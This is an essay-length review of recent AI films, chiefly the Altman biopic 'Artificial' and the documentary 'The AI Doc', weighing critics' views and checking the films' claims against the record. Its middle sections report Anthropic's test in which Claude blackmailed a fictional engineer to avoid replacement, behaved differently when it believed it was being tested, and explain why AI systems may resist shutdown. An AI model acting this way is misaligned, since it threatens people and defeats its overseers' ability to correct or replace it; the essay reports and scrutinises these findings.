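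Ike Barinholtz plays Musk much more broadly. Dellinger quotes the Financial Times describing "a ready-made 'Saturday Night Live' parody" and Variety describing a performance "just this side of caricature". Cheshire admired the film but thought Musk was played so broadly that the character almost doesn't work.

### Who gives the warnings

Hinton, Sutskever's professor and later his boss at Google, is the first to urge caution. He holds Sutskever back because he wants to know that such a powerful technology is safe. Yorke describes him and Mira Murati (Monica Barbaro) as the film's voice of reason. Jason Schwartzman plays a hippie-like character who warns about unchecked AI. Sutskever starts out in love with his creation and, in Artemyeva's account, ends up obsessed with the catastrophe it is likely to cause.

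It is less clear how this catastrophe would happen. Yorke takes the early scenes to imply that the invention could be disastrous in the wrong hands, which is a fear of misuse. Esquire Singapore's *Why a Movie About OpenAI’s Sam Altman Terrified Hollywood* (2026) quotes the podcast host Matthew Belloni, who read the script, as saying its message was that these men "could potentially end the world". That could happen if an AI system escaped its makers' control, or if someone used an obedient one to build a weapon. These dangers call for different precautions, but neither description distinguishes between them.

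The most specific forecast comes from Altman. "Countries will fall. Industries are gonna collapse," he says in the trailer, adding that he is excited to see it, according to PinkNews' *First look at Andrew Garfield as OpenAI billionaire Sam Altman in Artificial* (2026). The speech is probably Rich's invention. Garfield has said that he never met Altman and was playing "an interpretation of this person", as PinkNews' *Andrew Garfield ‘really scared’ of backlash to playing Sam Altman* (2026) reported. But the real Altman has made similar remarks. In 2015 he told a conference, at least half joking, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Garfield's Altman presents the upheaval as inevitable and himself as the person to guide people through it, so a viewer who distrusts him may well dismiss the forecast too. Yet economists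 and AI researchers who take no pleasure in the idea also expect AI to displace a lot of workers.

The film seems to place Hinton's caution at Google several years too early. In 2023 the real Hinton said he had until recently thought machines cleverer than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He did tell The New Yorker in 2015 that he expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. Asked why he carried on with the research, he said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Rylance's wise professor is easier to root for, but the audience would have learned more about how risky research gets done from a man who foresaw some of the harm and kept going because the work was so interesting.

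Sutskever's impatience partly makes up for this. Castillo describes him as "the man who could not wait for tomorrow's progress", and at first he wants to go faster than anyone around him. The enthusiasm of the film's most decent character therefore helps create the danger. Viewers who notice this have reason to doubt that good intentions are enough.

### How much of the science gets explained

By most accounts, *Artificial* explains little of the science behind AI. Castillo wrote that the science "plays second fiddle to the human drama". Yorke said that audiences have to settle for "broad strokes" of how OpenAI built its models. Cheshire heard more technical language, but he mentioned "flurries of tech jargon" that might overwhelm some viewers.

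Cheshire also wrote that OpenAI's young employees force a revolution "whose nature no one understands". This is close to a real scientific point, and the auction would be a good place to make it. Hinton's group had just won a contest for programs that name the main object in a photograph. With five guesses per picture, their program was wrong about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for the runner-up. Nobody had given the winning program rules for recognising a dog. It was a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by adjustable connections. The researchers showed it more than a million labelled photographs, and after each batch a procedure slightly adjusted millions of connections in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

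Companies bid for the group because this method worked better than writing rules. The method also makes alignment hard, as Alina saw in *Doomers*, because the finished network is a huge table of numbers and its makers cannot tell from those numbers what it has learned. This matters little when a network mistakes a dog for a cat, but much more when a far larger one controls other software and pursues goals over several days, because its makers may not know what those goals are until it acts on them. The film could make this connection in two or three lines of dialogue.

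Without such an explanation, the film has to convey its warning through mood. Castillo compared Damon Albarn's score to a funeral dirge and said that the characters seemed to be sitting on a bomb. A bomb creates suspense, but it is a poor model of failed alignment because everyone can tell when a bomb has gone off, while an AI system with a mistaken goal might look like a commercial success for years. Viewers who learn only the dread will be much like Marta, who was frightened by a folder that nobody opened, in that they won't know what the danger is.

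### Three scenes and the record

In the documented 2012 auction, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and the London start-up DeepMind bid by email for a company with no products, formed by Hinton, Sutskever and another student, Alex Krizhevsky. Hinton ran the auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe and stopped it at $44 million because he preferred to work at Google. Artemyeva gives that price in her review, but Yorke gives $20 million, so at least one professional critic came away from the film with the wrong figure. Both reviews also describe only two inventors, leaving out Krizhevsky, who wrote most of the code and gave the network its usual name, AlexNet.

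The film compresses Sutskever's first meeting with Hinton. Hinton has said in interviews that a student knocked at his office door one Sunday and said he had spent the summer frying chips and would rather work in the laboratory. Hinton gave him a paper on backpropagation, the procedure for working out how each connection in a network contributed to an error. About a week later Sutskever returned and said he didn't understand it. Hinton was disappointed, since the mathematics is basic calculus, but Sutskever had followed the calculus. He wanted to know why researchers, once they had worked out which way to adjust the connections, didn't pass the result to a more sophisticated method for finding the best settings. Hinton said the field spent years on that question. Rich shortens the week to a few moments and makes the question a public correction, but he keeps the essential fact that a teenager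 quickly saw something experts had not settled.

John, the Google executive who sees no money in AI, doesn't reflect how Google treated AI at the time, whoever inspired the character. In 2013 Google launched a photo search that used a neural network like the one it had just bought. In January 2014 it paid a reported £400 million for DeepMind. Sutskever spent part of that year working on a method for translating between languages, and Google later rebuilt its translation service around similar techniques. The industry also valued Sutskever highly. He told The New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him.

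This invention changes the story more than the other alterations do. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's founders were therefore reacting to a company they thought was too far ahead. In Rich's version, Google is too dull to see what it has, and Sutskever leaves for people with more imagination. A viewer would miss that OpenAI began as an attempt to make the race safer by joining it, and that it gave Google a new competitor. Amodei later left OpenAI over safety and started a third company. This sequence is one of the clearest examples of structural risk in the industry's history, and the film already includes everyone involved.

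### Sutskever as the hero

*We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) describes Sutskever as the film's hero, "struggling almost single-handedly to stop a dangerous tide". Castillo calls him so painfully earnest that he can't lie, even when the company's future depends on it. Artemyeva thinks this leaves Borisov, who plays Sutskever, with almost nothing to play, because by the second half the character is merely "an abstract idea of personified idealism".

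The real Sutskever had more help and was more cunning than the film's character. Murati supplied most of his evidence, and he waited until the board was less friendly to Altman. This doesn't make him a bad man, but he was taking part in a struggle for control of the company. An audience that sees only his sincerity will find it hard to understand why so many colleagues turned against him.

Rich had a partial excuse, because the script could not draw on Sutskever's deposition, which he gave in October 2025, the month Guadagnino finished filming. But Keach Hagey had already reported in her book in May that Murati and Sutskever began the move against Altman. The film's sceptical Murati is closer to that account than Myra, who soothes the chief executive in *Doomers*.

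The contrast between an honest scientist and a slippery salesman also suggests putting the scientist in charge as a remedy. Sutskever himself testified that a saint would find it very hard to reach such a position.

### What the critics disagree about

Cheshire makes the best case for Rich's approach. He argues that "personality, ego, and conflicting agendas" shape how AI enters the world, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while Google was withholding a comparable chatbot, partly out of caution. Within months, Google had rushed out a competitor. A more patient head of OpenAI might have delayed both releases, perhaps by a year or more. But Cheshire's claim is about how and when AI arrives, and it does not follow that personality explains why AI is dangerous.

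Artemyeva thinks the film makes this stronger claim. She says its whole argument is that the dangers "stem from the moral failures of humans who created it", and that it takes place in a simplified world where even clever people have become stupid to keep the message clear. If she is right, the film gives a false account of alignment, since the researchers who trained the boat-racing program had done nothing immoral. Cheshire, who saw the film at the same festival and published on the same day, found it subtler, predicting neither utopia nor dystopia, and did not think it came across as an indictment of the forces behind AI.

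Castillo and Yorke both noticed how little science the film contains. Castillo, who gave it a B, observed only that the science came second. Yorke praised the choice, writing that *Artificial* is about AI only as much as *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about Facebook's founders, is about Facebook, and that its real subject is the "social mechanics" that produce something like ChatGPT. This is a reasonable defence of a drama, but it works less well for a film that people may treat as a warning, because viewers can learn exactly how Altman won over Sutskever and still not know what Sutskever fears.

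Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, objected to the film before its premiere, based on the trailer. *Trailer for Altman biopic misses the real drama* (Albergotti, 2026) argued that turning a great start-up story into a Bond film without James Bond is "inherently less interesting than reality". The trailer came out on 8 September, the day OpenAI published its solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar award. Albergotti saw the coincidence as typical of a company that keeps reaching impressive milestones while fighting terrible publicity. Portraying Altman as a villain can account for the publicity, but it does not explain why so many talented people wanted to work for him or why the work succeeded.

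Albergotti seems to have guessed the film's tone correctly from the trailer, although a trailer is a poor sample of a film because its editors choose the most menacing lines. After the premiere, The A.V. Club's headline also called Garfield's Altman "a manipulative Bond villain". Whether the film is less interesting than reality is a matter of taste, but most of the critics who saw it did not find it boring.

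Critics even disagree about whether the film's Altman is a liar, though honesty was the main issue in the real Altman's dismissal. Cheshire calls him "forceful but duplicitous", while Yorke says he is the only consistent one among the film's many grifters because he "never feigns benevolence". Ordinary viewers will probably disagree too, and many will assume that their impression of Garfield is an impression of Altman.

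Dellinger reported that 11 of the first 12 reviews collected by the website Rotten Tomatoes were favourable. Artemyeva thought the film was bound to be popular because nearly everyone already agrees that its target could destroy humanity. If she is right, the good reviews partly reflect what critics already believed, and the film may confirm more opinions than it changes.

### Early responses

Amazon, which Jeff Bezos founded, owns the studio that dropped the film in June. On the day of the premiere, Altman said publicly that he "never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it" (Welch, 2026, *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*).

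Cheshire connected the film with a warning from inside the industry. About a month before the premiere, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, said in a public statement that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives soften this in the press and express their fear in private. Coxon was not talking about *Artificial*, but his statement will make the film's effect harder to measure. If worry about AI rises in January 2027, a simple before-and-after poll could not separate the film's influence from that of Coxon's statement and other news. Researchers would need to compare people who saw the film with similar people who did not, and ideally to choose at random who saw it.

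The only reported change in behaviour is Andrew Garfield's. He stopped using ChatGPT after playing Altman, just as he had left Facebook after appearing in *The Social Network*, according to ThePrint's *Andrew Garfield quits ChatGPT after playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. But an actor who has spent months working on a film is hardly a typical viewer. Facebook has also gained well over two billion users since *The Social Network* came out in 2010, so any damage the film did to its reputation did not stop it from growing.

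Cheshire expects the film to sweep newcomers along, since it requires no advance knowledge. That would improve on *Doomers*, which lost at least one newcomer in its first act. But this is one critic's guess about how other people will react, and a festival premiere probably drew few newcomers to the subject. For now, most people who have heard of *Artificial* know it from a trailer or from the dispute over who would release it.

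### How Amazon dropped the film and Neon bought it

Amazon MGM developed *Artificial*. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the studio was hurrying the project along, although nobody had yet signed a deal.

In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a cloud-computing partnership. On 19 June the company announced that it would not release *Artificial*, which was nearly complete and had been shown to test audiences, according to TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*. The studio had planned to release it in early 2027. Mike Hopkins, who runs Amazon MGM and Prime Video, reportedly told Guadagnino and the producers, according to The Free Press Journal. The New York Times reported that Guadagnino was shocked, because Amazon had supported the film until then.

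His agents showed it to other companies that weekend. Netflix and Focus Features soon passed, and A24 also passed. TheWrap named Mubi and Neon as interested. On 30 June Neon, the independent company that released *Parasite* and *Anora* in the United States, announced it had bought the worldwide rights. It reportedly paid about $20 million, half of what the film cost to make, according to The People's Movies' *Luca Guadagnino Artificial Neon*.

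### Why Amazon dropped it

An Amazon spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said the company believed that *Artificial* "will be better served if it were released by a different studio". Amazon denied that the film's subject or tone had anything to do with the decision, but did not say what had.

Amazon backed the film, invested in OpenAI, and gave up the film four months after investing, but the claim that the investment caused the decision is an inference. In *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, Cheng and Loving (2026) call the affair the starkest example of a technology company putting business interests ahead of creative freedom, but acknowledge that Amazon offered no reason. Bogen states as fact that executives shelved the film because of Amazon's ties with OpenAI, but he gives no source.

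There is some evidence for the inference. An unnamed source told Variety that the scathing portraits of Altman and Musk had cooled the studio's interest, Esquire Singapore reported. This contradicts Amazon's denial about tone, though the source was talking about the portraits and not the $50 billion. Altman had also been a guest at Bezos's wedding in 2025. The order of events is more persuasive than either point. Belloni found the script so unflattering that he was surprised Amazon had ever been involved, but Amazon must have read it before paying for the film, and so knew its tone before making the investment.

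Other explanations are possible. Guadagnino's previous film for the same studio, *After the Hunt*, had done badly at the box office, and one of Belloni's sources described *Artificial* as "grim" and "dark", qualities that tend not to sell many tickets. Three other companies also turned it down, perhaps because they had the same commercial doubts or perhaps because they were afraid of offending powerful people. Another of Belloni's sources favoured the second explanation, saying that "no major corporation would take a chance on it". Netflix and Focus declined to comment, so their decisions to reject the film are consistent with either explanation.

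Altman denies having spoken to Bezos about the film. Even if that is completely true, Amazon's executives could have worked out for themselves that a new partner would dislike it. If they thought there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that releasing the film would cost Amazon the full value of its investment, the expected loss was $50 million, more than the film's entire budget. Nobody has shown that they reasoned this way, but a studio whose owner has this much at stake could come under pressure even if nobody asks it to do anything.

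*Artificial* survived because it was almost finished and had a famous director and cast. Neon will release it earlier than Amazon had planned, after months of free publicity about a technology company not wanting to release it. But an executive who rejected an early script to avoid annoying a business partner would not have to announce it, so the public would never hear of it. One abandoned film is therefore a poor guide to how often commercial ties affect what studios make about AI companies.

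Neon has a multi-year agreement with Disney's streaming service Hulu, so *Artificial* will probably reach Disney's platforms after its run in cinemas. Many more people are likely to watch it there than in its first weeks, and most of them will not have read a review.

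## The AI Doc, a documentary that interviews the heads of AI companies

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* shows the real Sam Altman, rather than an actor, explaining how he means to keep AI safe. Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the 104-minute documentary with Charlie Tyrell. It premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher uses "apocaloptimist" to mean someone who takes the danger of catastrophe seriously but believes that people can still prevent it.

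Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that Roher's team held preliminary interviews with about 140 people and that he questioned more than 40 experts on camera. The project began partly with one of those experts, Tristan Harris. He approached the producers about AI after ChatGPT came out, as communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt points out in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. Harris co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology, and he hopes the film will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change and *The Social Dilemma* did for social media.

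### From a pregnancy to a call to action

Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, is expecting their first child, and he asks the people he meets whether they would have a child now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the model for a character in *Doomers*, would not. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks people should do whatever they would have done anyway. Altman answers, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." Viewers can compare these answers without technical knowledge, but they learn more about each man's temperament than about his evidence.

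The film presents the warnings first. Yudkowsky says he fears "the abrupt extermination" of humanity rather than its collapse. Harris mentions friends who study AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school. Roher panics, and Lindy tells him to find some hope.

He then interviews the optimists. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, tell him that technology has made life better before and will again. Others promise cures for diseases, solutions to climate change, and a future in which Roher's son can live as he chooses, perhaps as a poet on a Greek island. According to Splice Today's *Will AI Destroy or Save the World?* (2026), the island later dissolves into a homeless encampment in an animation.

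The next speakers are critics of AI's present harms, including the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*. This part covers faked videos, inequality, lost jobs, and the water and electricity that data centres use. Harris then describes a narrow path between releasing AI without limits and shutting it down.

By now Roher has concluded that five men hold most of the power, and he asks to interview all of them. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declines, and Elon Musk accepts but then says he is too busy, so the film shows an empty chair for each.

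Roher seems ready to finish *The AI Doc* (2026) with a promise to be a good husband and father, which Lindy dismisses as "kumbaya bullshit". The film instead ends with a call for viewers to press for regulation, openness, legal liability for companies that test inadequately, and an international agreement. Unlike most works about AI leaders, it gives viewers something to demand besides a new chief executive. Roher may have ended up less optimistic than his title suggests. In October he told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggling to put what he had learned out of his mind.

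### What viewers learn about how AI works

Between them, the interviewees explain a good deal:

- Developers grow a modern AI model from data instead of programming it, so they cannot say exactly what it has learned.
- An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to gain power and to stop people switching it off. Jeffrey Ladish, who studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, explains this idea, which researchers call instrumental convergence. A machine that has to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is dead.
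- An AI system could destroy people without hating them, as road builders destroy an anthill that happens to be in the way.
- The same abilities serve good and bad purposes. A system that can tutor one child according to her needs can also write propaganda aimed at her.
- Competition weakens safety testing, because a company that skips some of it may get ahead of one that doesn't.

A newcomer could learn far more from the film than from *Doomers* or *Artificial*, and it covers misuse, failed alignment and structural risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely and reviewed the film at length and favourably in *Movie Review*, could not recall anyone using the word "alignment". That hardly matters if viewers understand the idea, but they may miss one step in the argument. The description of models as "grown" explains why developers don't know what a model has learned, and the coffee example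 explains why a system with the wrong goal would be dangerous. Neither explains why training that rewards good behaviour might produce a wrong goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, supplies this step in *The AI Doc your questions answered* (2026), a guide for people who have seen the film. In its example, you train an AI to paint your house red, and it does. The AI may care about red houses, but it may instead have learned to seek your approval, to like bright colours, or to enjoy moving a brush. Each of these would produce the same red house but different behaviour in a new situation, and nobody can tell in advance which one the training has instilled. MIRI is a party to the debate, since it wants an international ban on building AI cleverer than people, but the example is sound and would have taken under a minute of screen time.

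The film's explanation of the race holds only under some conditions. Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction himself, objected that "the lab with the least safety wins" only if safety makes a product less useful and the competitors are roughly level. Some safety work makes products better. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it easier to control and easier to sell. Work that only delays a release, such as an extra month of testing, fits the film's account much better.

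### Two claims and the record

The film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 on AI safety stayed with the reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I cover AI for a living*. The safety figure is too low. The researcher Stephen McAleese estimated, organisation by organisation, that the field had about 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. Including policy and other non-technical work brought his 2025 total to about 1,100. His estimates are rough, since companies seldom publish the size of their safety teams, but even his 2025 technical count would have to be about three times too high for the film's figure to be right.

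Nobody has a good count to support the 20,000 figure either. It could be about right for everyone employed at the leading companies, including recruiters and sales staff, but too high for the scientists who design new models. With McAleese's technical figure, the ratio falls from 100 to 1 to about 33 to 1, which is still very lopsided, so the general point holds. But a viewer who repeats the number to a sceptic will lose an argument they could have won with a correct figure.

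The other claim is that an AI model tried to blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair if he shut it down. When Roher asks whether anyone taught it to do that, Ladish replies, "No, it learned to do that on its own."

Anthropic described the test in its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. The researchers told Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails showing that a newer system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails suggested that the replacement shared Claude's values, Claude tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs. But Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as sending pleas to the people in charge.

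Ladish is right that nobody told the model to blackmail anyone, but as Techdirt points out, his answer leaves out how hard the researchers worked to get the result. Weiss-Blatt says it took hundreds of attempts at the wording. She goes too far in treating this as a debunking, because researchers can still learn something about a model from a test they arranged, just as engineers learn about a car by crashing it into a wall. The test cannot measure how often such behaviour would happen in an ordinary office, and Anthropic wrote in a follow-up study that it had seen no evidence of it in real use.

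Some critics lost this distinction in their reviews. Splice Today called the episode a simulated exercise, but Silverstein, reporting for the festival, wrote that an AI system had learned to blackmail a chief executive "because it feared it would be replaced" and didn't mention a test. If a professional writer came away with that version, many viewers probably did too.

### What the chief executives said

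Roher asks Altman what steps the people in charge will take to reduce the danger. Altman describes building a new model, testing it carefully, releasing it gradually, and taking the next step if it proves safe. Roher looks confused. Altman adds that this is less flashy than a brilliant scientist finding one idea that makes AI perfectly safe, but it is what he believes will happen.

This method works well against some dangers. If a chatbot gives a few thousand early users bad medical advice, the company can find out and correct it before millions rely on it. But failures must be visible and small enough to survive, so the method fails if a model behaves better in tests than in use, or if the first serious failure is too severe to recover from. Anthropic's follow-up study gives some reason to worry about tests. Claude blackmailed the fictional executive in about 55 percent of runs when it stated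 that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent when it stated that it was being tested.

Roher could have based a follow-up question on OpenAI's own words. In 2023 its senior researchers wrote that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence", which MIRI quotes in its guide. OpenAI set up a team to find better techniques and disbanded it less than a year later. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI, and both appear in *The AI Doc*. They could have told Roher whether gradual release was the whole plan. He could also have asked what test result would stop a release, and who at OpenAI could insist on stopping it.

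None of the critics who describe Altman's interview mentions a question about November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired him. Helen Toner, who was on that board, said publicly in 2024 that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures. When he tells Roher that OpenAI tests its models very carefully, a viewer new to the subject has no way of knowing that a former director disputes his word on safety.

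Roher's best follow-up was about competition. After Altman said that OpenAI's lead gave it more room to test, Roher asked what would happen if it lost that lead. Altman said it would depend on who took over, and that he would worry most about a hostile foreign government. So the plan to test carefully relies partly on staying ahead, which no company can guarantee. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic even then. The interview was already old by the time cinemas showed it. Altman's first child was born in February 2025, so he probably spoke to Roher shortly before that.

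"You can't step in front of the train and stop it," Amodei tells Roher in a passage quoted by Liedtke (2026), in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk*. "You are just going to get squished." He also says that companies need government help to coordinate and to keep AI safe. He is describing structural risk, and he may well be right that one company's withdrawal would not stop the others. But he runs Anthropic, one of the companies in question, and by MIRI's account he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent. Roher might have asked what would make Anthropic pause, since in 2023 it had published a policy describing conditions under which it would.

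Hassabis makes the clearest point about remedies when he says that coordination would have to be international and that a shutdown would work only if everyone, including China, agreed to it. He spends much of his time on the benefits he expects. No account of the film mentions Roher raising Google's lapsed promise to Hassabis about military uses, which would have been a good test of how long a safety commitment lasts inside a large company.

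A chief executive can explain his company's plans and make commitments on camera that people can later hold him to. He is a much less useful source on whether his product is safe, because he has billions of dollars at stake and the audience cannot check his answers as he gives them. Mowshowitz describes Altman as soft-spoken, friendly and sombre, and a viewer may feel reassured by this manner without having learned anything about OpenAI's tests. Lawyers in the Oakland courtroom could show Altman emails and earlier testimony, but an interviewer without documents mostly finds out whether someone seems sincere.

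### Access and scrutiny

Many critics thought Roher had gone too easy on his guests. The reviewer Sarah Vincent wrote that he had better access than other documentary-makers but had sacrificed critical thought to get it. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) criticized Roher and Tyrell for giving both sides equal credence without really engaging with the executives' "gigantic conflict of interest". One audience member on Rotten Tomatoes compared the interviews to "guided PR".

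*A tale of two "AI" documentaries* (Muldowney and Bender, 2026) cites a report in Variety that the publicity teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed with the film. Their approval is weak evidence that the film was soft on the companies. Publicists can admire a fair film too, but it would be surprising if a searching interview had pleased all three teams. Bender, who was interviewed for the film, says she agreed to take part because she thought Roher wanted to make sense of the debate for his audience.

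Nobody has shown that Roher agreed to avoid any subject. He may not have known enough to press harder, and Mowshowitz defends him on that ground, arguing that someone without the background for hard questions does better to keep people talking earnestly than to fight them. The executives could also have refused to be interviewed. Zuckerberg and Musk stayed away even though Roher was a friendly director, and Altman never answered another director, Adam Bhala Lough, who filmed a computer-generated copy of him instead.

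Others defend the film as a primer. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found little new in it but thought it was for people who occasionally use a chatbot and don't know why chatbots are controversial. Shave, in *The AI Doc*, expected it to feel like "a gripping panic attack" to people who follow AI casually and to tell the well informed little they didn't know. Brian Tallerico (2026), a father of three, thought its greatest strength was that it started a conversation, in a generally warm review titled *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*.

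The defence is convincing for the first half hour, because a newcomer needs someone to explain what "grown" means and Roher's willingness to ask basic questions helps. It is weak for the interviews with executives. Unlike an expert, a newcomer who hears Altman's answer can't supply the missing objection, so the audience that most needs the primer also most needs a follow-up question. Roher could have asked one in a friendly voice, or cut from Altman to Leike.

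### Whether the balance is false

Mowshowitz thought Roher became frightened for "(simplified versions of) the right reasons". In his view, the film presents the arguments for extinction risk fairly, and they are strong enough to win the debate, while the optimists reply with little more than the claim that past technology turned out well. He found this reply informative because people on both sides, including Verdon and a member of MIRI's staff, praised the film as fair. He reasoned that if the optimists were happy with how the film portrayed them, viewers had seen their real case.

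An audience that hears careful warnings answered with cheerfulness will conclude that the worried side has won, but that conclusion is premature because it depends partly on whom Roher invited. Verdon and Diamandis are enthusiasts, and better arguments for lower risk exist, as Mowshowitz acknowledges, citing the economist Robin Hanson. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, has argued for years that language models lack abilities they would need to match human intelligence, but he isn't in the cast.

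Weiss-Blatt makes the opposite complaint in Techdirt. She accuses the film of false balance, in which a journalist gives a baseless view the same standing as a well-supported one, and she describes Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. But eccentrics aren't the only people who fear extinction. The cast also includes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, who shares the fear and is missing from her list of the film's "doomers". The 2022 survey of experts on losing control of AI also makes it hard to call the fear baseless. Experts disagree about this risk, so the film doesn't distort the state of opinion by showing their disagreement.

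Her criticism that the film leaves out relevant facts about its speakers is better. Harris appears as a moderate between two camps, and his narrow path gradually becomes the film's position. But his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, for work that included coordinating the extinction-risk community's messages. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The film could have included either fact in a caption, and by the same standard it should have shown the value of the executives' shares.

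Weiss-Blatt lists two falsehoods besides the blackmail story. One is a claim by Connor Leahy, who founded the AI company Conjecture, that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. She correctly replies that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and competition law already apply to AI, but those laws mostly punish harm after it happens. Leahy's comparison is fair for American permits, since a sandwich shop needs a permit and an inspection, and when the film opened no US federal law required either before a company released a new model. But it is inaccurate as a description of the law more broadly. In the European Union, makers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025.

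Hao warns in the film that people could run out of drinking water because of data centres. Weiss-Blatt counters with figures from Maricopa County, Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. The comparison shows that data centres are a small user across the county, but one large data centre could still strain a small local supply in a dry year. Weiss-Blatt adds that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500. Although that error was not in the film, it is a good reason for Roher to have checked Hao's claim.

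Some of the optimists' statements are at least as doubtful, but Weiss-Blatt doesn't list them. Muldowney and Bender object to one speaker's claim that AI can generate pictures "from scratch", because image generators work only after developers train them on huge collections of existing pictures. Another speaker notes that language models learn patterns, such as where full stops go, and concludes that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. Roher's real fault is that he challenges almost nobody, including these two speakers, which helps the optimists as much as the pessimists.

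### The critics of present harms

Bender, Gebru and Hao appear after the film has already spent a long time on warnings of extinction and promises of paradise. Engadget's reviewer wanted much more of Gebru, who appears only briefly. Roher never develops her argument about "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley. Tallerico wanted more on class and wealth, since someone would have to pay for a digital doctor for everyone. TheWrap's critic was surprised that film-makers had so little to say about AI companies taking artists' work.

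The film does cover present-day harms. Silverstein mentions suicides linked to ChatGPT, faked sexual images and the environmental impact of data centres. But the film moves through these quickly, and Muldowney and Bender add that many of the clips in this part come from interviews the audience has already seen. They much preferred *Ghost in the Machine*, which also features Bender.

More time on present harms might even have strengthened the warnings. Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had written with Bender and others on the dangers of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said the company had fired her. The dispute is directly relevant to Roher's question to the executives about whether companies can be trusted to examine their own products. Even viewers who doubt that AI will ever become smarter than people could learn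 from it what happens when safety research embarrasses an employer.

### Who has watched it

*The AI Doc* did poorly in cinemas. It opened in 786 cinemas and took $646,020 in its first weekend and $1,271,825 in two weeks, according to The Numbers' *The AI Doc*. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 105,000 people over the two weeks, and fewer than 70 per cinema over the opening weekend.

Far more people could see *The AI Doc* at home. It went on sale digitally on 14 April and streamed on Peacock, and Moore (2026) reported in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release* that it would run on Netflix in the United States for ten months from 15 September. That day, Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now watch it. That is an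 estimate of how many people have access, and neither streaming service appears to have published viewing figures.

The center also urged supporters to share the film with five people and host screenings, and it offers a discussion guide. Oprah Winfrey interviewed Roher in front of an audience that had just seen the film, according to a transcript on Cockatoo. SLUG Magazine's *The AI Doc* (2026) advertised a public screening in Utah for the autumn. Such events can reach people who would never choose a documentary about AI, but most of their organisers already care about the subject.

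Who speaks after a screening may also affect what the audience takes from it. At Dartmouth College on 28 May, a panel of professors told the audience at a well-attended screening that the film amplifies hype and anxiety that benefit AI companies, according to Dartmouth's *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*. Students there heard the film's warning and a criticism of its emphasis on the same evening, unlike someone who watched it alone on Netflix.

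No survey of the film's viewers seems to exist, so its effect on their beliefs is unmeasured. The available reactions come from critics, campaigners and people who chose to post a comment. The reviewer for Tom's Guide wrote that she left feeling uncertain and could not stop thinking about it, but she covers AI for a living, so her reaction may not be typical. Netflix usually publishes viewing hours twice a year, so a figure may appear early in 2027. That would give a better idea of the film's reach, but not of whether viewers could explain why an AI system might go wrong.

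## The Thinking Game and Ghost in the Machine, documentaries with and without a hero

*The AI Doc* sold about 105,000 cinema tickets in two weeks. Greg Kohs's *The Thinking Game*, a documentary about Google DeepMind, had about 300 million YouTube views in under three months. It follows Demis Hassabis, who ran the laboratory until August 2026. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance on 26 January 2026, has no hero. Veatch looks for the causes of AI's harms in old ideas about ranking human beings and in the interests of people who profit from those ideas.

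### Who paid for The Thinking Game

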